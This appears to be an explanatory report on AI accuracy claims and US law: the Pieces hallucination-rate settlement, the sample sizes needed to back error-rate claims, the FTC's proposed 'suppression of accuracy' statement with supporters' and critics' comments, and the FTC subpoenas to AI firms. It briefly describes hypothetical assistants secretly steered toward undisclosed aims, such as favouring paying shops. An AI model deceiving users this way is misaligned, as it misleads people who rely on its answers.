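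The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024. His office alleged that the company's figures for its hallucination rate were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about how accurate and safe the product was. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had represented the rate accurately. It paid no penalty, and the settlement didn't establish the true rate.

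For five years, Pieces must either define any metric it advertises and explain how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about known limits of its products and about uses that could harm patients.

A rate for "severe" errors depends heavily on how the company defines "severe". For medical summaries, it also depends on whether the company counts errors in the software's first draft or only those left after a doctor has corrected it. Hospital buyers have more expertise than phone users, but they can't tell from the figure alone which definition the company used or which version it checked.

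Such a claim needs a great deal of evidence. By the rule of three, finding no severe errors in *n* randomly chosen summaries puts the upper 95% bound at about 3/*n*. To bring that down to one in 100,000:

3/*n* = 1/100,000, so *n* = 300,000

A single severe error would raise the requirement to about 474,000 summaries. At the two minutes per summary assumed for the phone assistant, one person would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to review 300,000 summaries. Medical summaries would take longer because the reviewer has to read the patient's record.

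An AI grader could do the first pass, and people could check only the summaries it flags. If it caught 80% of severe errors, the company would need 375,000 summaries with no confirmed severe error, since 300,000/0.8 = 375,000. If its specificity were 99%, it would flag about 3,750 summaries for people to read. The company could afford that review, but it would have to prove that the grader catches 80% of *severe* errors, and if the product rarely makes them, there would be few examples to test the grader on. The company could insert severe errors into good summaries, although artificial errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

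The attorney general's announcement doesn't give the number of summaries Pieces had reviewed. A company that has checked 30,000 summaries and found no severe errors can support a claim of "fewer than one in 10,000", which would still be impressive.

### The FTC's "suppression of accuracy" proposal

Workado and Pieces were accused of overstating how well their products worked. On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about a different kind of deception, in which a company secretly designs its AI to pursue a goal that users don't expect. The FTC (2026) made the proposal because President Trump had ordered a statement on state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models".

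The FTC argues that AI companies' marketing has told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output they can produce, so customers reasonably expect accuracy. In the FTC's view, a company that steers outputs toward an undisclosed aim may be deceiving them, whatever its motive. Its example is a model secretly trained to answer factual questions in a way that corrects what its developer sees as "historical injustices". The agency also argues that Colorado's AI law could push developers to distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination, and that federal law overrides state requirements where the two conflict.

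The proposal largely excludes ordinary errors. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC generally doesn't have the same concern about inaccuracies that result from technological limits. Under this theory, the hypothetical assistant's 4% error rate wouldn't be deceptive, but it could be deceptive for its developer to secretly take money from shops to put their messages first in every summary. A false accuracy claim would still be unlawful under the ordinary rules, even if all the assistant's errors were accidental.

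A company could avoid liability by telling users plainly that its system puts another aim ahead of what they asked for. The notice would have to be prominent and persistent, so a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what would be adequate in practice. Publishing an error rate wouldn't serve as this notice, because the rate doesn't show what the system is designed to favor.

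### Objections and support

In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They accept that a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but argue that a chatbot is only useful if developers choose how it should behave, so there is no neutral version from which to measure distortion. They also argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment by singling out one side of a political debate. They warn that a later FTC could use the same power against chatbots' statements about climate science or vaccines.

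The think tank TechFreedom argues that most chatbot answers are noncommercial speech, which the FTC has no authority to police for objectivity. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, note that the FTC's chairman declined in 2004 to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", because he would have had to judge the news itself. They accept that product advice shaped by a hidden financial interest can be deceptive, so their objection probably doesn't apply to the example of the paying shops.

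Sayyed agrees with the FTC that secret, material differences between marketing and design can deceive people, but he objects to its evidence. The FTC infers one promise for the whole industry from various companies' slogans, although its own rules call for evidence of how customers understood each company's claims. The FTC also cites a finding that people accept AI output without checking it over 90% of the time, which shows that they rely on the output but not much about what they think the model was trained to do. The FTC cites only one news report, about an employee's remarks, to support its central claim that companies secretly steer models. Sayyed also objects that the FTC exempts some undisclosed limits, such as those for cybersecurity, without explaining why customers would expect them.

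Other critics include the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the eight other organizations that signed its *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026). Cato Institute researchers Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño are also critical, and argue in *Public Comment re* (2026) that replacing many regulators with one achieves little if the rules still burden innovation and expression.

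The argument for the proposal is that people depend heavily on AI for health, financial and personal advice, and someone who rarely checks answers is unlikely to notice that a developer has skewed them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, made a similar point in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). It called the integrity of AI systems a consumer protection issue but thought the proposal overlooked a significant problem.

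Supporters are right that secret steering is hard for users to detect, but the FTC hasn't shown how it would identify the "best" answer to a question about a marriage or a disputed period of history. Measurable claims don't raise this problem. The three advocacy groups accept the FTC's authority over marketing claims, and Sayyed cites Workado as a sound use of that authority. The older law matters far more than the proposal to a developer deciding whether it can advertise "96% accurate".

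The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed at the end of August 2026, and the FTC doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December. A final version would explain how the agency intends to enforce existing law, but it couldn't create binding duties by itself.

### The subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

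The FTC is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. On 14 October 2026 it sent them civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). A person familiar with the investigation told Curi that the FTC wanted marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further.

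On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson confirmed this and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The request for marketing materials could lead the FTC to examine accuracy claims, but the public reports focus on safety incidents and don't mention error rates. The FTC uses such subpoenas to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue, so they don't show that either company deceived anyone.

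### Checking three claims

Suppose the assistant's marketing team proposes three slogans. The developer has to compare what each would mean to customers with the evidence it already holds:

| Invented claim | Likely meaning to a customer | Evidence needed | Evidence held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "96% accurate summaries" | I can rely on 96 of 100 summaries | A random sample of real summaries from the current version, graded for errors and omissions | 40 of 1,000 had a material error; about 144 more left out something the user needed |
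| "Detects stress with 90% accuracy" | Nine in ten flags are right | Users' own reports from randomly chosen evenings, including evenings without a flag | 80 of 170 flags were right |
| "Answer urgent messages sooner" | I will reply faster than I do now | A randomized comparison with people who see the first line of each message | None |

The developer needs to reword the first claim, for example as "In our September 2026 test, 96 in 100 summaries had no wrong time, place, amount or name, and no reversed meaning. About 14 of those 96 left out something the user needed." Before using a shorter version, it should show the advertisement to a few hundred people and ask how many summaries in 100 they would expect to leave out something important. It can't advertise "at least 96%", because the 95% interval for the error rate extends to 5.4%.

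The developer should drop the second claim, since customers can't learn from it how much to trust a flag. The marketing team could say instead that the feature offers to silence notifications when it estimates that the user is stressed, and that about half of the flags in the test were wrong.

The third claim is about a benefit, so counting errors can't support it. Suppose people who see first lines answer 55% of urgent messages within an hour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, the developer would need about 1,500 volunteers in each group, counting one urgent message per volunteer. Its earlier study of 200 users can't replace this test, because everyone in it judged summaries, so it has no response times for people using first lines.
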